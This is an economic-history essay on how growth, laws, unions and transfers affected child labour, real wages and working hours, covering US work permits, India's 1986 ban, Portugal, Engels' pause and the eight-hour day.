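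### Violations and work permits today

Federal law still treats farms more leniently. The 1938 Act generally allows children to work from 14, or from 12 in agriculture. Sixteen-year-olds may do hazardous jobs on farms but not elsewhere. Children of any age may work in a family business outside manufacturing and mining.

Reported violations of federal child labour rules have risen by 400% over the past decade, according to *Contemporary Child Labor and Declining School Attendance in the U.S.* (Sorensen, Lyon and colleagues, 2025). Recorded violations depend on how many workplaces inspectors visit as well as on how many employers break the law, so the true increase could be smaller or larger.

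Sorensen and colleagues also asked whether the demand for illegal child workers pulls children out of school. They identified the industries with the most violations for their size, then used national trends and each area's earlier mix of jobs to predict how much those industries would grow there. Using predicted growth avoids counting growth caused by local teenagers leaving school. When the share of local jobs in these industries rose by 10 percentage points, public school attendance among 6- to 17-year-olds fell by about 7 points. Among young people living on farms, it fell by 29 points.

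Those numbers are less direct evidence of illegal work than they appear. The survey recorded jobs only for 16- and 17-year-olds, whose hours federal law does not limit, and some pupils who left public schools moved to private schools or home schooling. A 10-point increase in an area's share of such jobs is also very large.

Many states require a permit before a teenager can start work, usually with proof of age, a parent's consent and the planned hours. Jiacong Bao and Ashish Kabra studied federal violations from 2008 to 2020 and found 13.3% fewer cases, involving 31.8% fewer minors, in states that required permits. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stronger labour standards, summarises their updated results in *New research reveals how work permits reduce child labor violations*. In federal court records, 91% of child labour cases in permit states were "willful"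 or "repeated" violations, compared with 33% elsewhere. Bao and Kabra's explanation is that an employer who has signed a form stating the rules cannot later claim ignorance.

They also compared 118 government press releases about violations. Minimum-age violations appeared in 6.3% of cases in permit states and 11.1% elsewhere, while violations of the rules on hazardous work were about equally common. This pattern supports the idea that permit forms teach employers the rules, because most forms do not list the hazardous jobs. But the percentages imply that age violations appeared in only about four of 64 releases from permit states and six of 54 from the others. The larger data set is better evidence, although states that require permits may differ in other ways that reduce violations.

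Since 2021, legislators in at least nine states have proposed weakening or abolishing permits, and Alabama, Arkansas, Iowa and West Virginia have passed such laws. Supporters say permits burden employers and interfere with parents' right to decide where their children work. In 2025 West Virginia replaced permits for 14- and 15-year-olds with certificates that generally confirm only the child's age.

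The laws of the 1910s most needed proof of age, but Bao and Kabra found the largest reduction in cases, about 14%, where the permit required a parent's consent. Parents in Horner's district, by contrast, had helped to evade the law. If the finding is right, the likeliest reason is that few American parents now depend on a child's wage, so most have no motive to help an employer break the law.

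## What do growth and child labour bans do in poorer countries today?

Modern household surveys record the work and schooling of every child in a family, including unpaid work for their parents, along with the parents' earnings and the household's spending. Economists can use them to check whether the children who stopped working were the ones whose families had become richer or the ones a new law covered. Leonard Horner could not make this comparison. He knew how many children a mill owner admitted to employing, but not what their parents earned or whether a younger brother had gone to work on a farm instead.

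Older records rarely allow this. The Portuguese censuses of 1890 to 1911 counted only children's paid work and grouped everyone under 20 together. Goulart and Bedi, in *The Evolution of Child Labor in Portugal, 1850–2001*, can therefore say only that between 21% and 45% of young people had paid work in 1911, depending on whether the population includes children under ten.

Surveys also miss some of children's work, because parents may hide illegal work and many surveys leave out household chores. According to Edmonds and Pavcnik, the average 14-year-old girl in rural Nepal worked about 35 hours a week, nine of them on chores and none for pay.

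### The global count

*Child Labour* (2025), by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNICEF, estimates that 137.6 million children aged 5 to 17, or 7.8% of the age group, were in child labour in 2024, and that 54 million of them did hazardous work. The two United Nations agencies publish a joint estimate every four years, and the ILO was still using the 2024 figure in June 2026, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *World must accelerate efforts to end child labour* (2026). The estimate includes work on family farms but leaves out light work of under 14 hours a week at ages 12 to 14 and most non-hazardous work from age 15. It relies on national surveys that represent 60% of the world's children, according to the International Cocoa Initiative, which works against child labour in cocoa farming.

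In 2000, 245.5 million children, or 16%, were in child labour. The number fell to 151.6 million in 2016, rose to 160 million in 2020 and then fell by 22.4 million, of which Asia and the Pacific accounted for 21 million. In sub-Saharan Africa the share of children in child labour fell from 23.9% to 21.5% after 2020, but the population grew so fast that the number stayed at about 87 million. Governments had promised to end child labour by 2025. Ending it by 2030 would take progress 11 times as fast as in recent years, according to UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025).

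Nearly every country now has a minimum working age, so having such a law cannot explain why Asia has done so much better than Africa at reducing child labour, but differences in enforcement or income might.

### When families get richer

Income per person accounts for about 41% of the variation between countries in the share of 7- to 14-year-olds who work, according to a regression by Edmonds and Theoharides. But richer countries also tend to have better schools and stronger governments, so this comparison can't show what growth alone would do.

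Vietnam is a better test because its incomes rose quickly. Child labour there halved during the 1990s. Edmonds used surveys from the start of the decade to estimate the income families considered bare subsistence, and found that families rising above that level could account for 80% of the decline. Some of that 80% may be due to other changes that came with higher incomes, such as a new school in a prospering village.

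Rice prices allow a sharper test, because a higher price makes a child's work in the paddy field more valuable but also makes the family richer. Before Vietnam freed its rice trade in the 1990s, the government held the price down and one in five children worked in rice production. The sharp and lasting price rise that followed reduced the number of working children by about a million. In Côte d'Ivoire, where cocoa farmers faced a lasting price cut, child labour rose and schooling fell.

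Both countries resemble the second row of the worked model's table, where adults earn enough for parents to take their children out of work without any law requiring it. Family income mattered more than the value of the child's work.

A temporary boom can draw children into work even though it brings families more money. In Brazil, more children worked while coffee prices were briefly high, much as cotton drew American children out of school in 1919. The Brazilian children took over other tasks from parents who were working longer hours on the coffee, and apparently did not pick beans themselves. In Peru, the growth of coca farming brought more children into illegal drug work, but children also worked more, mostly at home, when the government suppressed the crop. A boom may harm some children even if the average child does better.

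Growth can also bring work into the home. A programme in the Philippines gave productive assets to families with child labourers. The families' food supplies became more secure, but children who had not been in child labour became more likely to enter it, sometimes in hazardous work. The worked model does not cover this effect because all the children in it work for an employer.

Manufacturing itself seems to have little effect on child labour. After allowing for income, Edmonds and Theoharides find that manufacturing's share of the economy accounts for only 4% of the remaining differences between countries, and that countries with more manufacturing have slightly fewer working children. They also cite a study linking tractors and irrigation pumps to a decline in child labour on Egyptian cotton farms.

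### India's 1986 ban

India's Child Labour Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from listed jobs, including mining, construction, and making matches and hand-rolled cigarettes. It largely exempted farming, and families could still employ their own children. Employers who broke the law risked a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 rupees or at least three months in prison.

Few employers who broke the ban were punished. Between 2002 and 2008, inspectors made more than 3 million visits and found about 163,000 violations, and about 8,700 cases ended in conviction. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a false age certificate cost 100 rupees. Some factories gave work to adults to take home to their children, which the law allowed.

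*Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2015) uses national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94 to study the ban. Child work fell throughout this period, but less among children under 14 than among those aged 14 to 17. Relative to the older group, the younger children became 2.6 percentage points more likely to work after the ban.

They explain this by extending Basu and Van's model. Suppose a family needs 10 a week to get by, the adults earn 6 and a child can earn 4, so one child goes to work. After the ban, employers expect to pay an occasional fine or bribe, so they cut a child's pay to 3. The family now has only 9, so it sends a second child to work. In the surveys, children's wages fell by about 8% relative to those of older workers, although only 4% of the young people in the sample had a recorded wage.

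The comparison between age groups is weak evidence because something else may have been drawing older teenagers out of work. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also compared children of the same age. An eight-year-old girl's family was more likely to need her earnings if her brother was 12 than if he was 15, because the ban could lower a 12-year-old's pay but not a 15-year-old's. Children aged 6 to 9 with a sibling aged 10 to 13 became 0.4 percentage points more likely to work than others of their age, a rise of a quarter on the rate before the ban. Among children aged 10 to 13, the effect was 0.9 percentage points, or about 8%.

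Tests that used siblings of other ages, or a false later date for the ban, found no such effect. The effect appeared only in states where employers were more likely to be inspected, as the explanation predicts, although the inspection figures date from 1997 to 2005. But in the simpler comparison between age groups, the effect was small and could have been due to chance when the sample was limited to 13- and 14-year-olds, or to the six months on either side of the ban.

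Parents who hid illegal work from interviewers would have made the ban look more successful than it was, so lying can't easily explain the result. In 2015 Bharadwaj and colleagues concluded that the affected families ended up slightly worse off. They dropped that conclusion from the later version, *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, where they found no economically meaningful change in assets or calorie intake.

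India most resembles the third row of the table, in which a ban reduces what children can earn and adult pay does not rise to compensate. In that row everyone obeys the ban, so the family loses the child's whole wage. Indian families could send more children to work, and most of the extra work was in jobs that the Act did not ban. Only 8–10% of working children had been in the banned jobs, while the partial ban in the earlier example had to cover more than two-thirds of all labour to have any effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues accept that much higher fines or stricter enforcement might have worked.

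Other laws have often done little. Manacorda found a jump in work at the legal minimum age in the American census of 1920. Edmonds and Maheshwor Shrestha, in a study cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, looked for the same jump across many countries and found none. In Brazil, Caio Piza compared people born in neighbouring weeks, some of whom were just young enough for a ban to cover them. White workers whom the ban covered did better as adults than those it did not cover, while covered non-white workers did worse. One possible reason is that white families could better afford to lose a child's wage and send the child to school.

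Pressure from abroad can be more effective than a national law. In the mid-1990s, when the US Congress was considering a ban on imports made with child labour, Bangladesh's garment export factories dismissed more than 10,000 children under 14. But even in Bangladesh's cities, only 1.2% of children aged 5 to 14 were paid employees in 2002, so a boycott of factories could not have reached most working children.

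### Paying families to use schools

Instead of forbidding child labour, cash transfers make it cheaper for parents to keep a child out of work. Mexico's Progresa programme gave poor families money if their children attended school. Edmonds and Theoharides report that such programmes raise schooling and sometimes reduce child labour. More schooling does not always mean less work, since a child can do both. When Mexican families in the programme suffered a crisis, they kept their children in school, as the payment required, but also sent them out to work.

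A payment can keep a child out of work even if it is much smaller than the child's wage. In the third row of the table, the adult earns 6, the child earns 3, and parents keep the child at home once they have 8 without the child's pay. A payment of 2 is enough, although the family's income drops from 9 to 8. This is close to what happened in Ecuador, where a lottery among poor families decided who received a transfer worth about 7% of monthly spending. The transfer did not require children to attend school, but it reduced their paid employment by 78%. Families gave up more in children's wages than they received, so their total income fell.

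In Kathmandu, Edmonds and Shrestha tested paying children connected with carpet factories to attend school. The payments were worth a fifth of what the children could earn by weaving, and while they lasted, hardly any of the children wove. When the researchers returned after a year and a half, they found no lasting effect on schooling or work.

The lapse in Kathmandu suggests that these families were not in the trap in the first row, where one push is enough to end child labour for good. The evidence is weak, though, because that trap depends on adult pay, and a small experiment takes too few children out of the labour market to raise it. A national programme might raise adult pay, but would cost far more. Giving families money can also increase child labour, as it did in Malawi and Zambia, where families used unconditional transfers to expand production at home.

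### Portugal in order

Portugal industrialised late, and its records show how growth, schooling and law followed one another. In 1891 Portugal set a minimum age of 12 for factory work, but the law did not cover farms. In 1904 a labour inspector reported that some factories listed children under ten in their registers. The minimum age stayed at 12 for almost eighty years.

| Year | Children of 10–14 at work | Minimum age in industry | Years of compulsory school |
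|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 46% | 12 | 3 |
| 1950 | 81%* | 12 | 3 |
| 1960 | 43% | 12 | 4 |
| 1970 | 16% | 14 | 6 |
| 1981 | 17%* | 14 | 6 |
| 1991 | 9%* | 16 | 9, for those starting school from 1986 |

*Ages 12 to 14 only. Older children are more likely to work, so these figures are too high to compare directly with the others.

Most of the fall in child labour in Portugal came in the 1960s. Income per person more than tripled between 1950 and 1973, and the number of tractors per 1,000 farm workers rose from 7 to 29 between 1960 and 1970. The share of children doing unpaid work, mostly for their own families, fell from 28% to 5%, while the share doing paid work fell only from 15% to 11%. The minimum working age did not apply to family work, and Portugal raised it to 14 only in 1969. Goulart and Bedi conclude that children left work because the economy needed less unskilled labour, and that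 the laws tended to come afterwards.

That seems right for the minimum age but is less certain for schooling. In 1964, in the middle of the steepest fall, the government raised compulsory schooling from four years to six. Enrolment in the fifth and sixth years rose from 23% to 60% over the decade. Tractors and school places increased over the same period, so we cannot tell from the timing how much each contributed to the fall.

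Emigration also helped to raise adult pay in Portugal by making workers scarcer, as a child labour ban does in the worked model. Almost a fifth of the population left between 1950 and 1973, mostly people of working age, and rural wages tripled between 1958 and 1972. The 1960s therefore fit the second row of the table, with adult pay rising and children leaving work without an effective ban, although scarce labour as well as better machines raised the pay. Goulart and Bedi think that emigration also kept older teenagers at work to replace those who had left. The share of 15- to 19-year-olds at work fell only from 84% to 74% during the 1960s.

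Child labour probably fell less abruptly than the census suggests. Officials analysed only a fifth of the 1970 returns, and later surveys in which adults reported when they had started work show a steadier decline.

Serious inspection came last, with factory visits rising from 1,500 in 1997 to about 11,000 in 2002. Inspectors found 40 child workers in 2002. Some employers may have stopped hiring children because they expected a visit, but most of the decline in child labour had happened before the extra inspections began.

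## Did British workers' wages rise with the machines?

Nardinelli's explanation for the decline of child labour depends on working families having become better off, and in Basu and Van's model parents withdraw their children from work only when adults earn enough. Economic historians disagree about when British adults began to earn enough. They mostly agree on how many shillings employers paid, but not on real wages, or what those shillings could buy. According to Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier.

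Lindert and Williamson (1983), in *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution*, estimated pay from 1755 to 1851 for groups ranging from farm labourers to white-collar workers. They concluded that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which they thought settled most of the debate. In 1998 Charles Feinstein, using more detailed household budgets and better price data, found a rise of only 12% between 1780 and 1840.

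*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares Feinstein's figure with output per worker, which rose by 46% over the same sixty years. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. "Engels' pause" now refers to the decades of early industrialisation in which output per worker is said to have risen much faster than real wages. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

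Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that the gap between 46% growth in output per worker and 12% growth in pay was too large. Feinstein's pay figures, combined with Allen's own price index, give a rise of 18%. Allen's method should have given 39% for output per worker, and newer estimates of national output give 38%. With these corrections, output per worker rose about twice as fast as pay instead of nearly four times as fast. Two other series, one from the economic historian Gregory Clark and the other from Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, show larger gains for workers.

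| Estimate | Rise, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |

### Bread, working days and family size

Estimates of real wage growth depend heavily on which prices are used. Feinstein's and Clark's estimates of money wages are almost the same, but between 1815 and 1851 Feinstein's real wage rises by 21% and Clark's by 51%, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's appendix. Allen's rises by 25%.

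A price index depends on the share of the family budget given to each item. In 2005 Clark gave food 67% of the budget and clothing 12%, while Allen gave food 73.5% and clothing 8%. Suppose pay and food prices both rise by 20%, the price of clothing halves and nothing else changes. With Clark's weights, prices rise by about 7% and the real wage by 12%. With Allen's, prices rise by 11% and the real wage by 8%.

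The sharpest argument was over bread. Clark at first put it at only 18.5% of spending, partly because he relied on a political pamphlet of 1734, and later raised the figure to about 30%. He also estimates bread prices from wheat prices, because he suspects that bakers were selling worse bread. Allen uses recorded bread prices, which were for a loaf of legally fixed quality. He thinks bread became cheaper relative to wheat because milling improved and because, from 1757, magistrates no longer set bakers' mark-ups. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen. They are not neutral, since stagnant wages suit their argument, but Clark has only indirect evidence that bread got worse.

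Most long-run series also calculate annual income from day wages by assuming that people worked 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf instead use 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, then compare these with day wages to estimate how many days people worked. If a man hired for the year received cash and keep worth 300 shillings, and a day labourer earned one shilling a day, the labourer presumably worked about 300 days to earn as much. By this method, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

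A labourer who works 310 days instead of 250 earns 24% more at the same daily rate. Whether he is better off depends on why he works more, which may be to buy the new goods in the shops or to feed more children. The method assumes that men could move freely between yearly and daily work. If day labourers often failed to find work, they earned less than the estimates suggest.

A 12% pay rise adds nothing to income per person if the average earner has to support 5.6 people instead of 5. Britain's population grew by 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next fifty years, and fast-growing populations usually have more children per adult. Families had also lost the money that women and children used to earn by hand spinning, and a series of men's wages does not include that loss.

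### What workers made and what they bought

Even when real wages are calculated from the prices of the goods workers bought, a lag behind output per worker does not show that owners kept the difference. Suppose a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth, which sells for a shilling a yard, and receives 60% of the proceeds. He earns 60 shillings, enough for 60 loaves at a shilling each. A better loom then raises his output to 140 yards, and competition between mills pushes the price down to ninepence a yard. The cloth now sells for 105 shillings, and his 60% comes to 63. If bread still costs a shilling a loaf, his real wage has risen 5% while his output has risen 40%, even though his share of the proceeds is the same.

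His pay has risen by 40% measured in cloth, exactly as much as his output, but by only 5% measured in bread. The mill owner's income has also risen by 5%, from 40 shillings to 42. The rest of the gain went to the people who bought the cloth.

Crafts argues that something like this happened to the whole economy. Calculating labour's share requires measuring pay against the prices of what the country produced, but Allen had used the prices of what workers bought. Crafts had annual estimates of output prices that did not exist when Allen wrote. The three series give very different estimates of labour's share.

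| Labour share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56.5% | 55.8% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark | 58.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Allen had checked his result in current prices and still found that workers' share of income fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he used older estimates of national income. When he later used contemporary tables of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, he got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. The evidence now favours Crafts on this point. Profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 28% in 1840, but mostly at the expense of landowners' rents.

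Workers did not become prosperous even though their share of income held steady. Crafts estimates that what their pay could buy rose 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose 44%. Much of the difference arose because the price of exports such as cotton cloth fell. A given quantity of British exports bought only a little over half as many imports in 1840 as in 1801. Since the cotton mills sold most of their output abroad, much of the benefit of cheaper cloth went to foreign customers.

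### ITIF's reply

In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, objected to how people use Engels' pause in AI forecasts. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* calls the story of greedy owners and unpaid workers "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". (It also attributes the phrase "Engels' pause" to Engels, although Allen coined it.) ITIF points to disputed wage data, debt from the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and slow productivity growth. It adds that competition forced owners who bought new machines to cut their prices, so they could not keep the gains for long.

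The point about productivity is the strongest. By Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Suppose a man earned 10 shillings a week in 1770. If his pay had followed the national average, by 1830 it would have bought what 11s 5d bought in 1770. If it had kept up with output per worker, it would have bought what about 12s 6d bought in 1770, roughly one shilling a week more.

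Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851. Steam power spread late, adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830 and twenty times as much between 1850 and 1870.

Population growth also held wages down. Before industrialisation, wages fell if the population grew faster than about 0.5% a year. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) estimates that the extra population growth up to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in that earlier economy. They actually rose by 12%, so he suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome. Allen's simulation supports him, because the pause in wage growth almost vanishes when Allen removes population growth from the model.

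War and bad weather are less convincing as a full explanation of slow wage growth. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that both raised food prices. But the war ended in 1815, and in the 1820s real pay rose by only about 2% while output per worker rose by nearly 8%. ITIF can still point to the debt, which outlasted the war.

ITIF's claim about wages is harder to defend. ITIF quotes an article, probably Lindert and Williamson's, which found that material gains after 1820 were even bigger than optimists had thought. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with slow productivity growth, since output per worker rose by only a third between 1820 and 1850. If real wages had nearly doubled over those years, labour's share of income would have had to rise from 59% to more than 80%, and no modern estimate comes close to that.

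ITIF also denies that workers had to wait fifty years for a rise. Yet ITIF (2020) reported Crafts's finding that wages grew by only 12% between 1770 and 1820. ITIF cites the published version of Crafts's paper for the stable labour share. The labour share in his series stays between 59% and 65% from 1820 to 1860, which is good evidence that owners as a class did not take the workers' share, but workers still had a long wait for a substantial rise.

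### The handloom weavers

A national average can also hide a collapse in one trade's pay. The number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820. Crafts puts their average weekly pay at 75 pence in 1770, 276 pence in 1805 and 75 pence again in 1830, when most prices were higher than in 1770.

Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce the budget of a weaving family of six near Colne, in Lancashire. In 1814 the family could earn 52 shillings a week, which left 46s 9d after paying for the looms and the rent. In 1833 it could earn 12 shillings, which left 7s 9d. A parliamentary committee found that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers had a reason to exaggerate because they had asked Parliament for help, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

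*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, attributes the collapse in weavers' pay between 1800 and 1820 to the power loom, but the dates only partly fit. Average weekly pay across the cotton industry, including factory workers, fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815 and 108 in 1820. Factory pay barely moved, so the weavers must account for nearly all of the fall. More than half of it came by 1815, when power looms were still rare, so the early fall was probably caused mainly by newcomers crowding into the trade.

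The power loom ended any chance of a recovery. The number of power looms rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to 100,000 by 1833, and by the mid-1820s one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 by 1847 and 3,000 by 1862.

Some hand weavers stayed in their trade because Lancashire had no other booming trade and the weaving mills preferred women and children, who cost less. Others turned down mill work that paid better. E. P. Thompson describes weaving families who worked together at home, talked or sang as they worked and chose when to eat. In his account, a weaver who entered a mill fell from "a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or a 'hand'".

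### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo had seen both parts of this history. After riots in 1779, cotton workers stopped resisting spinning machines because the people they displaced had found work in weaving. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought this experience persuaded many economists that machinery would always be as painless. In May 1817 Ricardo rejected the argument, made in a letter from the writer John Barton, that machines could reduce the demand for labour.

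In 1819 Ricardo joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief and told the House of Commons that wages too low to support workers were one of "two great evils". That August, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, soldiers broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demonstrating for political reform in Manchester, where weavers were very angry. Ricardo published his new chapter on machinery in 1821.

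The chapter gives an example of how a machine can hurt workers without making its owner poorer. A capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 profit from the necessities, which leaves £5,500 for wages the following year. His wealth and profit are unchanged, but more than half the jobs are gone.

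Workers lose when an employer buys a machine with money that used to pay their wages. The loss is smaller if the machine brings in enough for the employer to save more and hire again. Ricardo wrote in a private letter in 1821 that if machinery could do all the work labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

### Why pay rose after 1840

Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages rose by 123%, leaving wages about 17% higher than if they had only kept pace with output per worker. An explanation has to cover why output grew faster than before, why workers kept their share of it, and why wages rose by more than output per worker did.

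Allen attributes the stagnation of wages mainly to a shortage of capital, an argument that resembles Ricardo's. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Capital was also a poor substitute for labour, since every new worker in a growing town needed housing, drainage and equipment. After 1800, better technology and a growing population raised the demand for capital faster than owners could save. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%, and pay stood still. The high profits then paid for more investment, and by around the middle of the century there was enough capital for pay to rise with output.

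Allen fitted the model only to income shares in 1770 and 1860, so the timing of changes between those years is a fair test, and the model reproduces the turn in wages. But Crafts's figures show much less of the shift from wages to profits that the model was meant to explain. The evidence for the model's account of investment is stronger. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% a year from 1830 to 1860. Crafts's estimates imply that more capital per worker accounted for about half of this acceleration, and better technology and organisation for most of the rest.

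Acemoglu and Johnson favour new kinds of work as the explanation for rising wages. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair and accounting, and American methods gave unskilled workers technical tasks using standardised parts. Allen's class tables, which Crafts cites, show growth in better-paid jobs, with the number of lower-middle-class families rising from 253,000 (8.6% of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4%) in 1846. Much of the growth in these jobs came before 1850, which is when Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks became widespread. Wage series based on manual workers' earnings leave out a weaver's daughter who became a shopkeeper, so these jobs may have improved living standards by more than real wages show.

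Of the explanations for rising wages, cheaper food depends most on a change in the law. Until 1846 the Corn Laws restricted grain imports and kept bread expensive. If their repeal had driven the rise in wages, wages adjusted for the prices of what workers bought should have grown faster than wages adjusted for the prices of what they produced. From 1830 to 1860 the two measures grew at almost the same rate, 1.01% and 0.99% a year, so there is little sign that repeal had raised wages by 1860.

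American grain, which arrived in quantity after 1870, is a better candidate. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by 1.03%, so nearly all the overtaking came in those decades. Allen thinks cheap grain was not decisive, because his model predicts rising wages without it. But the model's errors grow after 1860, and it leaves out both food imports and emigration. Millions moved to North America and Australasia, which probably raised wages at home by making workers scarcer, as emigration later did in Portugal.

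Secure legal status for unions and votes for working men came too late to have started the rise in wages. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. Parliament lifted the outright ban on unions in 1824 but gave them secure legal status only in 1871. Many working men in the towns could vote from 1867, and many in the countryside from 1884.

Unions and votes are a more plausible explanation for the years after 1860, when pay grew faster than output. But American grain and mass emigration arrived in the same years, and a national average cannot separate their effects from those of unions and votes. Unions may also have kept pay from falling behind again, which the figures would not show. But for about thirty years pay kept up with output while most workers had neither a secure union nor a vote. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that workers gained "only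 when" power shifted is therefore too strong for wages, unless the campaigns and factory laws of the 1830s and 1840s already count as such a shift.

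## What brought shorter hours, safer work and healthier cities?

Real wages don't measure working hours, workplace injuries or child deaths from diarrhoea. All three have fallen greatly since 1850, but for different reasons.

### Shorter hours

In 1870 workers in most of the countries that industrialised early worked more than 3,000 hours a year, or 60 to 70 hours a week for 50 weeks. The figures come from the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, as presented in Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020). Annual hours have since fallen by nearly 60% in Germany and by about 40% in Britain. They fell slowly from 1870 to 1913 and steeply from 1913 to 1938. Holidays also grew, and Dutch workers went from four days a year in 1870 to almost 38 in 2000.

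Technology can shorten the working week by raising hourly pay. A man who earns 20 cents an hour makes $12 in a 60-hour week. If better machines raise his pay to 30 cents an hour, he can make $15 in 50 hours. In Whaples's survey of economic historians, more than 80% agreed that growth and higher wages were the main reason the American factory week shortened before the Great Depression. About two-thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main cause.

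The American factory week fell from about 69 hours in 1830 to 60 in 1890, though the law did very little to shorten it. New Hampshire and Pennsylvania declared a ten-hour day in the 1840s, but employers and workers could agree to a longer one. Eight states passed eight-hour laws in the 1860s with the same exception. Massachusetts passed the first enforceable ten-hour law in 1874, and it covered only women.

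Unions won some cuts in working hours directly. Strikes in May 1886 shortened the week for about 200,000 industrial workers, and carpenters' strikes in 1890 won the eight-hour day for nearly 100,000. But Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, the largest union of the 1880s, thought the 1886 campaign would fail because low incomes forced men to accept long hours. Workers wanted a shorter day only if their daily pay stayed the same, and most employers refused those terms.

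Britain is a harder case because it had both high wages and early factory laws, including the Ten Hours Act of 1847. Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found that in 1870 Britain had the shortest working year of the countries he studied and Belgium the longest. By 1913 some continental countries had nearly caught up with Britain. Huberman thought each country's legal, labour and political history played a role, but he and Minns were later more sceptical of government policy in "New World" countries. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses evidence from New Zealand to dispute their method and conclusions.

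### The eight-hour day in America

The average American factory week fell from 57.3 hours in 1909 to 51.3 in 1919, a larger drop than in the previous three decades. *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919* (Whaples 1990) examines the causes across 274 cities and 118 industries. In a later summary of the results, Whaples attributes about half of the fall to the wartime boom, a fifth to the drop in immigration and a seventh to the growth of unions. That leaves roughly a sixth for electric power, government policy and everything else.

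The boom probably shortened hours in other ways besides raising pay. Real wages rose by about 18% between 1914 and 1919, while hours fell by 7.7%. In cities where wages were 1% higher, hours were at most 0.13% lower. If the same relationship held over time, higher pay would have cut hours by at most about 2.3%, less than a third of the actual fall. Workers were scarce, so an employer who insisted on a long day could lose staff to one who did not. The boom may also have contributed to the growth of unions.

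Immigration affected working hours in the steel industry. Blast-furnace workers typically worked 84 hours a week. They struck in 1919 and lost. In 1923 US Steel cut the shift from twelve hours to eight, after President Harding had pressed it to do so and Congress had restricted the immigration that supplied men willing to work such long hours.

State laws limiting hours covered only about 12% of employees in 1920. They made little difference to average hours across cities, and Whaples suggests that states may have passed them after hours had already fallen. But some laws did reduce hours. In Fall River, a textile city in Massachusetts, 90% of workers worked 54 hours a week in 1914, which was the legal maximum for women. By 1919 the maximum was 48 hours, and 97% worked exactly that. Wages alone are unlikely to explain why nearly everyone worked the legal maximum in both years.

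The federal government also intervened. In 1916, to prevent a national strike, Congress gave railway workers a basic eight-hour day with extra pay for longer hours. During the war the National War Labor Board, which settled industrial disputes, almost always awarded the eight-hour day when employers and workers disagreed about hours. Whaples estimates that the board's awards account for about 3.4% of the decade's fall in hours.

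### The forty-hour week

During the Depression many employers shared the remaining work among their workers, and the factory week fell from about 50 hours in 1929 to about 35 in 1934. The Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week in 1933, but it did not become law. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set national age limits for child workers and required employers to pay time and a half for work beyond forty hours. By then hours were already well below their 1920s level, so the question is whether the Act kept them from rising again.

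Costa (1998), in *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, compared wholesale trade, which the Act covered, with retail trade, which it did not, between 1938 and 1950. She found that a 5% cut in the standard week, roughly from 42 hours to 40, reduced the share of people working more than 40 hours by at least 18%. If 50 of every 100 workers had worked more than 40 hours, the cut would have left 41 or fewer doing so.

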